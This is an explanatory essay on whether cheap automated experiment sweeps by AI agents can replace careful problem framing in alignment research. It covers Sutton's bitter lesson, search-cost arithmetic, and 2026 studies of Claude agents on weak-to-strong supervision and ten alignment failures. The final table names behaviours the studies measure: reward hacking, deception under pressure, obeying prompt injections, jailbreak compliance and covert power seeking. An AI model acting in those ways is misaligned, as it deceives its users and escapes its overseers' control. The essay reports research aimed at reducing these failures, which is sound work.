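# Brute-force experimental search as a substitute for careful problem framing in alignment research

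## The claim that cheap experiments can replace careful framing

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental. A researcher suspects that some way of training a language model will make it more honest, or less willing to help with a crime, then trains a model that way and measures the result. Until recently a person had to carry out each of these steps, so researchers ran few experiments and thought carefully about which to run. In 2026 AI agents began to run the whole cycle for a small fraction of a researcher's wage. Some researchers concluded that careful thought beforehand had lost much of its value, because they could test a hundred ideas within a week and had little need to argue about which was best.

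Framing means deciding, before experiments begin, what question to ask, which options count as possible answers, what measurement would settle the matter, and when to stop. A sweep is a large set of experiments that covers many options with little prior argument for any one of them. Its search space is the set of options it could in principle try, and its score is the number used to rank its trials.

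Take a chatbot that flatters its users, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study of August 2026, ran a sweep against it on a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B. Before the agents began, the researchers had made these decisions:

- **The question.** They narrowed sycophancy to one behaviour: caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.
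- **The options.** An agent could submit any program that trained the model in about half an hour on one graphics processor. It could make its own data or draw on permitted public sources, but it could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test material.
- **The score.** Three sets of test questions measured the behaviour. On each, the researchers computed how much of the distance to a perfect result a method had covered, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), so that a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. They then took the geometric mean of the three fractions.
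- **The stopping rule.** A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the results stopped improving.

The geometric mean shows how much a framing decision can matter. A method that covers 0.9 of the distance on two tests and nothing on the third has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean because they wanted methods that helped everywhere. The wording of the question matters just as much. A chatbot that praises every poem, good or bad, flatters people without caving to any belief they have stated, so methods found by a sweep against caving won't necessarily stop the flattery. The researchers also had to choose which failures to study, and sycophancy was one of the ten they picked. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a short summary of the study by Anthropic, the AI company that sponsored it, acknowledges that the ten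 were narrow compared with the failures of production models, and gives political bias as an example of something the study did not measure.

Within these limits, the agents read the literature, invented training methods, and dropped the ones that failed. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, defines taste as the intuition that guides a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. It distinguishes strategic taste (which mountain to climb) from tactical taste (how to climb it). In the sycophancy sweep, people made the strategic choice. Chen and colleagues recommend this arrangement, in which a human chooses or builds the tests, agents find promising methods at a scale no human could match, and humans refine what the agents find.

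### Why problem selection was expected to gain value

Many researchers drew the opposite lesson from cheap research labour. They reasoned, as economists would, that when one input becomes abundant, the scarce inputs it must be combined with become more valuable. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, the econometrician Isaiah Andrews (2026) told his doctoral students that if models go from adequate to great at coding, writing and proofs but stay bad at taste, judgement and problem selection, he expects high returns to those last three skills. The AI researcher Shunyu Yao had predicted a similar turn for AI as a whole in *The Second Half*, which argues that effort will shift from solving problems to defining them now that a general recipe for training models works. The fullest statement for alignment is Africa (2026), *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, which sorts the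 field's work by how hard it is to automate. Execution to a specification, such as running a known test on a new model, is at the easy end. What Africa calls formalization, turning a vague worry into a precise question, is much harder. One example is defining deceptive alignment (a model only pretending to share its developers' aims) precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it tests the right thing. Three of the five research agendas he was considering still lacked precise questions. He expected AI to speed up formalization perhaps twofold, with no step change within 18 months, so he advised funders to stop paying for implementation and to invest heavily in people with good taste.

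Some evidence supports the premise that models lag here. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The stakes may also be high. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the choice of which research directions receive abundant AI labour could plausibly account for much of the variance in how well the future goes.

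Andrews notes that this view depends on models not coming to do all intellectual work better than people. If they did, investing in any human research skill, including good taste, would bring little benefit. The brute-force claim would hold even if models never acquired taste, which makes it more interesting than the objection that they soon will.

### The brute-force claim

The claim appears in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a post about nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a single open problem. Each copy, which Anthropic calls an automated alignment researcher (AAR), proposes an alignment method, runs the experiment, reads the result and tries again. The AARs far outscored two human researchers. From this, Anthropic suggests more generally that today's models may well lack taste, meaning a feel for which ideas will work, but that the volume of their ideas might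 make up for it. If experiments are cheap enough, agents could "brute force" their way to the findings of a high-taste researcher, and might also succeed in directions that researcher would have abandoned.

The argument for replacing judgement with volume is that taste is valuable because it saves experiments. A researcher who can run only ten trials and sees a thousand possible ideas must discard 990 of them untested, so her success depends on whether a good one is among the ten she keeps. Once she can test all thousand, her taste still saves money but no longer changes what she finds. It may even have made her miss good ideas before, since any filter discards some of them along with the bad, and researchers who trained in the same places and read the same papers probably discard the same ones. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how research works, separates throughput (running more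 experiments, faster) from exploration quality (choosing more informative ones). In those terms, the bet is that enough throughput makes up for low exploration quality.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues go further in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical companion to Anthropic's post. They find it debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity" if taste is judged only by how the chosen directions turn out, leaving aside qualities like elegance. Their problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Estimating the probability that each label is correct would be elegant, but in practice it might do worse than simple self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They also report that the AARs succeeded in many directions they had expected to fail. When they had Claude write out a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many that sounded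 principled did not work, and the agents made much slower progress than when they started from a vague direction and adjusted as results came in. This is direct evidence against one kind of advance thinking, but the thinking was Claude's, and the researchers did not repeat these development runs at full scale.

If all of this is right, brute-force search still replaces less of framing than its name suggests. Anthropic expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating ideas to evaluation, meaning setting experiments up well enough to trust their results. Wen and colleagues likewise expect it to move to the design of evals, the tests against which agents improve their methods. Choosing those tests is part of framing, and arguably the hardest part. Anthropic also picked its problem because success had a single objective measure, which it says most alignment problems lack.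 Wen and colleagues present their agents as a way to free people for the vaguer and riskier bets that most need human judgement, which is close to what Africa wants.

The two camps are closer than they first appear, since both expect human judgement to matter for the score. They disagree about the options, that is, whether it is still worth arguing over which methods to try. The brute-force claim is strong on that narrower point. Extending it to the question and the score as well is much more ambitious, and people usually justify doing so with an argument from the history of AI.

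### Sutton's bitter lesson

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on what seventy years of AI research had taught. The biggest lesson, he argued from four cases, is that general methods that take advantage of computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin (Sutton, 2019).

In 1997, a chess program using massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer chess researchers had been pursuing methods based on human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly. They said that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and it was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting the game's special features, and all of it proved irrelevant once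 others applied search at scale, together with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Early computer vision methods looked for edges, or for the simple solids (generalized cylinders) that might make up an object. Modern neural networks use almost none of this and perform much better.

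Sutton's explanation is based on the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as though their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the person who built it in, but later it holds the system back because it complicates the method in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Search and learning are the two techniques that seem to keep improving however much computation is added. Sutton also gives a deeper reason, which is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and every simple scheme for space, objects or symmetry fails to capture them. He concludes that the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us", so people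 should build only the methods that can discover such complexity.

In his notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen counts Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, as a hybrid of search and chess knowledge. It examined some 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the match, adjusted the value of a rook when the pawn blocking its file was in a position to capture. Experts had derived many others by studying games that earlier versions of the machine had lost. Nielsen grants that AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone, supports Sutton's view. But he guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that a purely self-taught program of that kind would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also objects that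 Sutton's lesson is about what wins "ultimately", which could mean in the next five years or the next hundred, so it gives no guidance to someone who must choose a method now.

### From how systems work to how researchers work

Sutton was writing about what to put into AI systems, and the brute-force claim extends his argument by treating the research process as such a system. In this analogy, the researcher's sense of which ideas are promising corresponds to the chess expert's feel for a position, experiments to the positions that Deep Blue examined, and the falling price of an agent's hour to the falling price of computation. Sutton's essay partly supports the extension, since he closes by calling for agents that can discover as people can, instead of agents that contain what people have discovered. The parallel is fair up to a point, because a researcher who insists that her intuition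 about training methods is irreplaceable sounds rather like the chess programmers who still defended methods based on human knowledge of the game in 1997.

The chess case has one feature with no obvious counterpart in alignment research, though. The rules of chess defined winning before anyone wrote Deep Blue's code, so a program could check whether it had won as often as needed, without error and with very little computation. The same is true of Go. Speech and vision are less clear-cut, but a listener can write down what a speaker said, and a person can say whether a photograph contains a dog. The experts Sutton describes were wrong about how to win at chess, but no one disputed their understanding of what counted as a win. His four cases are therefore evidence about how to answer a question that someone has already posed, but very little evidence about how to pose one.

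Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, raised a related objection within days of the essay's publication. *A Better Lesson* argues that every success on Sutton's list took a lot of human ingenuity, and that learning from data only moved that ingenuity elsewhere. People design the network and its training regime. They also assemble the training set and encode in its labels what they want the system to learn, which in Brooks's view builds in knowledge as much as writing a rule by hand does. He calls it sleight of hand to count only the labour that disappeared. He gives the example of a network trained for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would do that, because people know that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned the equivalent from tens of millions of training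 images. By Brooks's argument, the agents in the flattery example were free to try anything only because several people had worked to decide what flattery was and find tests for it.

Sutton's essay also advises researchers on where to look, and deciding to take that advice requires strategic taste. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on OpenAI, which had far less money than its rival DeepMind and staked the organisation on the belief that simple methods would work at a large enough scale. That bet shaped OpenAI's hiring and even its legal form. OpenAI did not choose it by trying every possible research strategy and keeping the one that scored best.

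A defender of the analogy can answer that framing is the next kind of hand-built knowledge that search will replace. Defining sycophancy as caving to a stated belief relies on a simple scheme for the contents of a mind, which is what Sutton tells researchers to give up. Perhaps "sycophancy" and "deception" are like the generalized cylinders of early computer vision, tidy categories that a large enough search would replace with messier, more accurate ones. Researchers' attachment to these categories proves nothing, since, as Nielsen remarks, people easily confuse the pleasure of understanding a problem from first principles with the best way to attack it. Africa argues for the value of taste but takes a version of this objection seriously. He reports the view that brute force already substitutes fairly well for intuition in machine learning, and grants that taste may be only the point at which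 people stop seeing their own reasoning steps, and so may be "quite searchable".

The reply is partly right, as the vision case shows. Researchers once took care in posing the question "Where are the edges in this picture?" as a step towards saying what the picture showed, and learning made that step unnecessary. Plenty of framing in alignment is probably like that. A sweep may well find a way to stop a chatbot from caving without establishing whether it caves because its training rewarded agreement or because it never held a firm view, even though that question seems to need answering first. But learning could skip the question about edges only because researchers had already framed the larger question of what the picture showed, and had labelled pictures to score the answers. A search over definitions of flattery would also need a way to score them, since otherwise it would have nothing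 to optimise. Researchers who have such a measure have already framed the larger question.

Another objection is that hand-built knowledge is still useful in some fields, even where the goal is clear. Nielsen reports an exchange with two scientists who use machine learning in physics. Kyle Cranmer observed that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how subatomic particles behave, are nearly impossible for standard deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries that the physics must obey. Without those symmetries, a network seems to need far more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and said that combining such knowledge with deep learning had brought rapid progress in fields including protein folding and molecular dynamics. He thought that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the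 domain is weak or hard to express mathematically.

Rezende's criterion favours sweeping over training methods for honesty. Nobody has a symmetry principle for honesty, and researchers' hunches about which method will produce it are the kind of weak knowledge that search has tended to beat. But a sweep cannot rank even two trials until someone has specified exactly what honesty is, and researchers who cannot write down what makes a method work often cannot write that down either.

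## When trying everything costs less than thinking first

Once researchers have a question and a score, they still have to decide whether to argue about which methods look promising or simply try them all. The choice depends mostly on which option takes fewer resources, which they can work out with a short formula.

Let c be the price of one trial and p the hit rate, the share of options in the search space that are real successes. If a sweep draws options at random and the researchers can recognise a success, they will need 1/p trials on average to find the first, at an expected cost of c/p. With a hit rate of one in a thousand and trials at $20 each, that comes to $20,000.

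Suppose instead that they first spend an amount F on framing. They read, argue and rule out options that look hopeless, so that successes make up a larger share of what is left. If this multiplies the hit rate by k, the expected total becomes F + c/(kp), and framing pays only if

F < (c/p)(1 − 1/k).

With k = 5, framing cuts the expected number of trials from 1,000 to 200, which saves $16,000 at $20 a trial and $1.6 million at $2,000 a trial. The economic argument for brute force is that framing takes the same thinking in both cases, but its value falls in direct proportion to the price of a trial. The table below keeps p at one in a thousand and k at 5. Its last column uses the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers in their August study.

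| Price of a trial | Expected cost without framing | Saving from framing | Researcher hours the saving would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,600,000 | 10,667 |
| $200 | $200,000 | $160,000 | 1,067 |
| $20 | $20,000 | $16,000 | 107 |
| $2 | $2,000 | $1,600 | 11 |

At $2,000 a trial, a researcher could spend five years working out how to improve the odds of success fivefold and still save money, but at $2 a trial she would have to do it in a day and a half.

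The formula also limits how much framing can save. Doubling the hit rate saves half the cost of the sweep, and multiplying it by 50 saves 98%, but even perfect insight can't save more than c/p. If the researchers' filter throws out good options at a higher rate than bad ones, k is less than 1, and framing does harm even when it takes no effort. This may explain why Wen and colleagues' agents made slower progress when Claude wrote out a pool of ideas in advance.

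The value of framing depends on the ratio c/p, so trials that take fewer resources make framing less valuable only if researchers keep asking questions of the same difficulty. If each trial takes a hundredth of the resources but researchers move on to problems where successes are a hundred times rarer, framing is worth as much as before. Framing done once can also serve many sweeps. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) gives a small example from tuning models for tabular data. Nearly all of the gain that a language model adviser seemed to achieve in few trials came from the default settings it started with. Someone had worked out those defaults earlier, and an ordinary search that started from them did as well within a few trials.

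### What a trial cost in 2026

In April, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours of work, or $22 an hour, including model calls and training runs. In August, Chen and colleagues reported about $4 an hour for an agent's model calls alone, so the two prices aren't directly comparable, but training was cheap too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgement, prices an hour on a comparable graphics processor at $2.50, so each half-hour training run would have cost a little over a dollar.

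The formula uses the price per trial, which can be roughly estimated from the August study. Five agents worked on each alignment failure for up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods. That is at most 240 agent-hours, or $960 in model calls. Renting a processor for each agent throughout would add about $600, bringing the cost to around $10 per trial.

Human researchers in the same study had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which at $150 an hour is $1,200. Suppose that one method in 150 counts as a hit. A sweep without a human idea then costs about $1,500, and an idea that improved the odds fivefold would save $1,200, just enough to cover a full day of the researcher's time. In practice, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, so the researcher's time would have saved nothing. The agents did some framing themselves, though, by surveying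 the literature first. When Chen and colleagues removed this step from a sweep against sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that some advance thinking is still worth paying for when a machine does it at $4 an hour.

### How far random trials can reach

The average number of trials needed to find a success can mislead anyone deciding how many to run. With a hit rate of one in a thousand, the average is 1,000 random trials, but that many trials have only a 63% chance of including a success. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000. In general, if a share q of the options is good enough, K random draws have a 1 − (1 − q)^K chance of including at least one of them.

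Fifty-nine random draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one option in the top 5%, whether the space holds a thousand options or a billion. This helps explain why small random searches do so well. But if nearly everything in the space is bad, even the top 5% may be worthless. Having the same chance of finding an option in the top one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws. At $10 a trial, the first search costs $590 and the second about $300,000.

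Search spaces also grow exponentially with the number of choices. A method with d choices and m settings for each has m^d combinations, so ten choices with five settings each make nearly 9.8 million. Trying them all at $10 each would cost about $98 million.

Researchers faced this problem long before they had AI agents, when tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate. The usual approach was grid search, which takes a few values of each setting and tries every combination. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that drawing combinations at random usually works better, because only a few settings matter much. If there are two settings and only one affects the result, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of the important setting, while nine random trials test nine. The advantage grows with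 the number of settings. In an example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a grid limited to 60 trials over six settings can test only about two values of each, while random search tests 60.

Bergstra and Bengio found that different settings mattered on different data sets, so experience with one data set was little help in designing a grid for the next. They also compared random search with a careful mixture of expert tuning and grid search on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network with 32 settings to choose. Random search did equally well on four of seven data sets and better on one. Here random search replaced one kind of advance thinking, although people had still chosen the 32 settings and the range of each.

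How far brute-force search can replace thinking first depends on how many choices matter at once. A formula in the survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) shows this. If the good region covers half the range of each of the n settings that matter, a random draw lands in it with probability (1/2)^n. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once takes 95 draws when n is five, about 3,100 when n is ten, and about 3.1 million when n is twenty. Settings that don't matter don't increase the number of draws needed.

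Random search is the crudest kind of sweep because it learns nothing from its own results. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) gave several methods 24 hours each to tune 14 settings of a small language model in five-minute trials. Random search ran more than 560 trials, but over half of them crashed for lack of memory. A standard statistical method, which uses past trials to estimate where good settings are likely to be, ran only about 320 trials and found much better settings. It also beat the language-model agents that used machine-learning knowledge to search the same 14 settings. So a sweep can improve as it runs without anyone thinking hard beforehand. Knowledge still helped a little, since the best result came from a hybrid in which Claude Opus 4.6 revised a statistical optimiser's suggestions on 30% of trials.

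### Costs that cheap trials do not remove

If the framing leaves the answer out of the search space, brute-force search can't find it, however cheap each experiment is. In Li (2026), *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, two AI agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Their search space included six pretrained networks for turning video into features. The 100 best experiments all used V-JEPA 2, which reached an average precision of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the larger version of DINOv3. If the list had left out V-JEPA 2, no number of experiments on the other five networks would have shown the agents that a better one existed.

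If a person must read each result, at a cost of r, then each trial costs c + r, and r does not fall when computation gets cheaper. Ten minutes of a researcher's time at $150 an hour is $25. If one trial in a thousand succeeds, framing that improved the odds fivefold would save $20,000 even if the experiments were free.

Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them. The researchers therefore had each agent write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and used other copies of Claude to check the paper against the code. People could then concentrate on the methods with the best scores. This leaves them much less to read, provided that the score reliably picks out the right methods. Wen and colleagues say that they spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would have needed to come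 up with the solutions themselves. But checking can also take more work than producing the results. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. A correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

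Some trials are expensive because the failures they look for take a long time to appear. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. If a failure appears in one of every twenty three-day runs, a researcher needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same arithmetic as before. On one processor at $2.50 an hour, testing a single method would cost more than $10,000. If one method in a thousand works, framing that raises the hit rate fivefold would save about $8.5 million. Chen and colleagues expect such costs to make alignment improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

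One response to slow experiments is to find a quick test that predicts their results. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, Wen and colleagues' agents ran a small experiment on the assumption before starting full training, without being told to. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast whether a method will work, so that only the most promising methods get long runs. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well current models can predict an experiment's score. The models' errors were about halfway between those from guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the minimum that random variation allows. Better forecasts would make compute-heavy sweeps practical, but choosing which experiments to skip is a form of thinking first.

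Keeping trials quick can also shrink the search space. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, they let it create training data but not propose new training methods, to keep each attempt quick. It tested just over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, but more attempts could not have produced a solution that required a new training method.

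### Measuring the value of judgement

The formula is only useful if someone can estimate k. TasteVal comes close to measuring k for the judgement a researcher uses while working on a problem someone else chose. The benchmark's eight machine learning tasks include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The researcher, a person or a model, describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent carries them out. Every researcher gets the same agent, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the result. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on one processor or 120 hours of clock time, whichever comes first.

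Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. To compare two runs, they measure how much computation the stronger run needed to reach the weaker run's final score. If an expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that a model passed after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude.

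Good judgement clearly saved computation. To match the final score of OpenAI's older model o1, the experts needed only an estimated 7% of the computation it used, a k of about 14. Models of that generation often did little more than sweep the hyperparameters of their first working solution. But the 40 processor-hours in a run cost only $100, so even a k of 14 would save at most $93. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary. Hiring an expert to save computation isn't worthwhile on tasks this small, though the same skill would easily pay for itself on a training run costing millions.

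A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the price of judgement is falling along with the price of trials. But extra thinking doesn't always save money. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more while it waited for experiments to finish. It became about 1.38 times as efficient with computation, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. Its total costs rose by 53%, so even with the efficiency gain, reaching a given score cost roughly 11% more. On more expensive hardware, the same amount of thinking could have saved money.

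These multipliers are for serial computation, where experiments run one after another. A multiplier of 2 means the same result takes half the time on the same machine, but not necessarily that half as many machines would be enough. If trials are independent random draws, a thousand processors working for an hour are as good as one working for a thousand hours. But a researcher who learns from each result can use faster serial computation to run more rounds, while a larger cluster only gives her more experiments per round. Suppose a method depends on ten yes-or-no choices, and each choice shows its effect only once the earlier ones are right. She can settle them in about ten trials if she runs one at a time, but if she must launch every trial at once, she needs all 1,024 combinations to be sure of including the right one.

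Much of the appeal of brute-force search comes from running trials in parallel. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That should work best when the result of one trial is little help in choosing the next. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages research ideas for AI agents. During a project, the system can switch between testing many ideas at once and testing fewer at a time so that it learns from the results more often. The paper's theoretical analysis finds that breadth is most valuable when there are many plausible directions and only a few good ones.

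Every TasteVal task came with a problem and a way of scoring answers. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried withholding the score and describing the goal more loosely. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Jaffe and Sherburn consider the ability to choose problems worth solving part of research taste, but they did not measure it. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, and to forecast AI progress from this trend, they had to assume that this ability was improving just as fast.

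## What automated sweeps have achieved against a fixed score

A sweep is most likely to succeed when researchers have fixed the problem and the score in advance. The best evidence so far for the brute-force claim comes from two 2026 Anthropic studies that met this condition. In both, teams of Claude agents searched for ways to train a model and outscored human researchers who had worked on the same problem.

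### April: a strong model with a weak teacher

The April study took up a problem that OpenAI researchers had introduced three years earlier in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Developers usually correct a model by having people rate its answers, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers asked what would happen when models became too capable for people to judge their answers. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, for instance, nobody can reliably say whether the code is safe to run. The researchers had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large model to stand in for the superhuman AI.

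They first train the small model on questions with correct answers. The small model then labels a new set of questions, making many mistakes, and the large model is trained on those labels. To see how well the large model does with perfect labels, they also train another copy of it on the correct answers. The large model might learn to copy the small model's mistakes. But if it already learned the task in its earlier training, even flawed labels may be enough to show it which task to do, and it can end up performing better than the small model.

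The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much better. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the formula as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the student's, and "strong ceiling" is that of the copy trained on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25. A student no better than its teacher scores 0. A PGR of 1 doesn't mean perfection, since in this example the student would still get one question in five wrong.

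Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident predictions. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

Wen and colleagues ran their search on a task of this harder kind, in which the model reads two chatbot replies and picks the better one. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23.

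Then they started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a sandbox (a closed computing environment), the code for the researchers' own methods, a vague suggestion about where to start, and access to a shared forum and code store. The researchers moved the correct labels from the sandboxes to a separate server. An agent would devise a method, train the student with it, and send the student's predictions to the server, which returned a PGR. The agent could then post its findings, read the other agents' posts and try again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

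After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. With the accuracies in the example above, the two researchers would have raised the student from 60% to 64.6%, and the agents to 79.4%, just short of the ceiling. The search cost about $18,000.

### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of the simplest, which reached 0.68, mostly changes the order in which the student trains on the teacher's labels. The student first trains twice on the half of the labels that the teacher gave the highest confidence. It then trains three times on the whole set at half the learning rate, so that the doubtful labels can adjust what it has learned without overwriting it. One of the four methods that the researchers had tuned also trained on confident labels, so the agents got a large improvement from what looks like a modest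 variation on a known idea.

The method that reached 0.93 is much more elaborate. It looks for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better replies from worse ones, without using labels, and gives more weight to examples where the teacher agrees with this pattern. After some ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards the ones that make the student's judgements more confident and consistent, meaning that the student prefers the same reply whichever of the two comes first. Finally, the method pools the predictions of 16 separately trained students.

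Wen and colleagues don't say how many of the successful directions they had expected to fail, or how often the ones they believed in worked. Without those numbers, their surprise can't show that their judgement was worse than picking at random.

The agents also reasoned about their results between trials. Wen and colleagues contrast them with evolutionary search, which keeps and varies high-scoring ideas but ignores everything about a trial except its score. If one badly chosen setting makes training collapse, an evolutionary search may abandon the whole idea, whereas an agent can find the cause in the training logs, fix the setting and run it again. In development runs, the agents did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing. The April result is therefore evidence for many trials combined with quick judgement between them, and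 weaker evidence about what many trials could achieve alone.

### How fair the April comparison was

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day for all seven days, they put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's August study paid its human researchers, their time would have cost $16,800, close to the agents' bill. The agents worked seven times as long, started with code the researchers had already tuned, and were free to invent new methods, while the researchers had confined themselves to four existing ones.

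People running as many experiments as the agents might well have beaten them. If so, the gap between 0.23 and 0.97 mostly reflects the number of trials, not the quality of the ideas. That would be consistent with the brute-force claim that more trials can make up for weaker ideas. But it would count against the stronger claim that human judgement has nothing left to add, because judgement would still improve results when the number of trials was equal.

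The problem also suited the agents. Anthropic calls it "unusually well-suited to automation" and says the result is certainly not a sign that models have become general-purpose alignment scientists. Each training run took less than two hours, and the server could score any set of predictions with a single number. The agents could make unlimited submissions, so they could tune their methods to the same questions that produced the 0.97. Outside that setting the results were mixed, and one of the agents' top methods brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

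### August: ten alignment failures

Experiments on weak-to-strong supervision prepare for a future problem. In August, Chen and colleagues turned to ten failures that a deployed model could plausibly show today, and ran a separate search on each.

Before a search began, four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed the literature and wrote up each published method as a recipe for other agents. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. Their briefing defined the behaviour to fix, named the tests, and gave the target model's current score on each. In every round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up the best. Another copy of Claude checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour, a separate program scored it, and the agent posted the result and the code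 for the others to build on.

Each round was a fresh session, so an agent's only record of its earlier rounds was a file of notes. Sharing results on a forum seems to have helped. In a search for ways to reduce sycophancy, the agents closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. Across all the searches, the agents wrote up 1,601 methods.

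The researchers scored every search the same way as the one against sycophancy. On each of three to five tests, they measured the share of the headroom that a method closed, where headroom is the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of those shares, and it was zero if any of its test scores did not improve.

To check that training hadn't ruined the model for other purposes, the researchers tested every method on three public benchmarks: 300 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and 200 prompts with instructions that a program can verify (IFEval). The researchers disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three fell entirely below the untrained model's.

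The best valid method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom.

| Alignment failure | Behaviour that the tests measured | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
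| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
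| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently instead of signalling what it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

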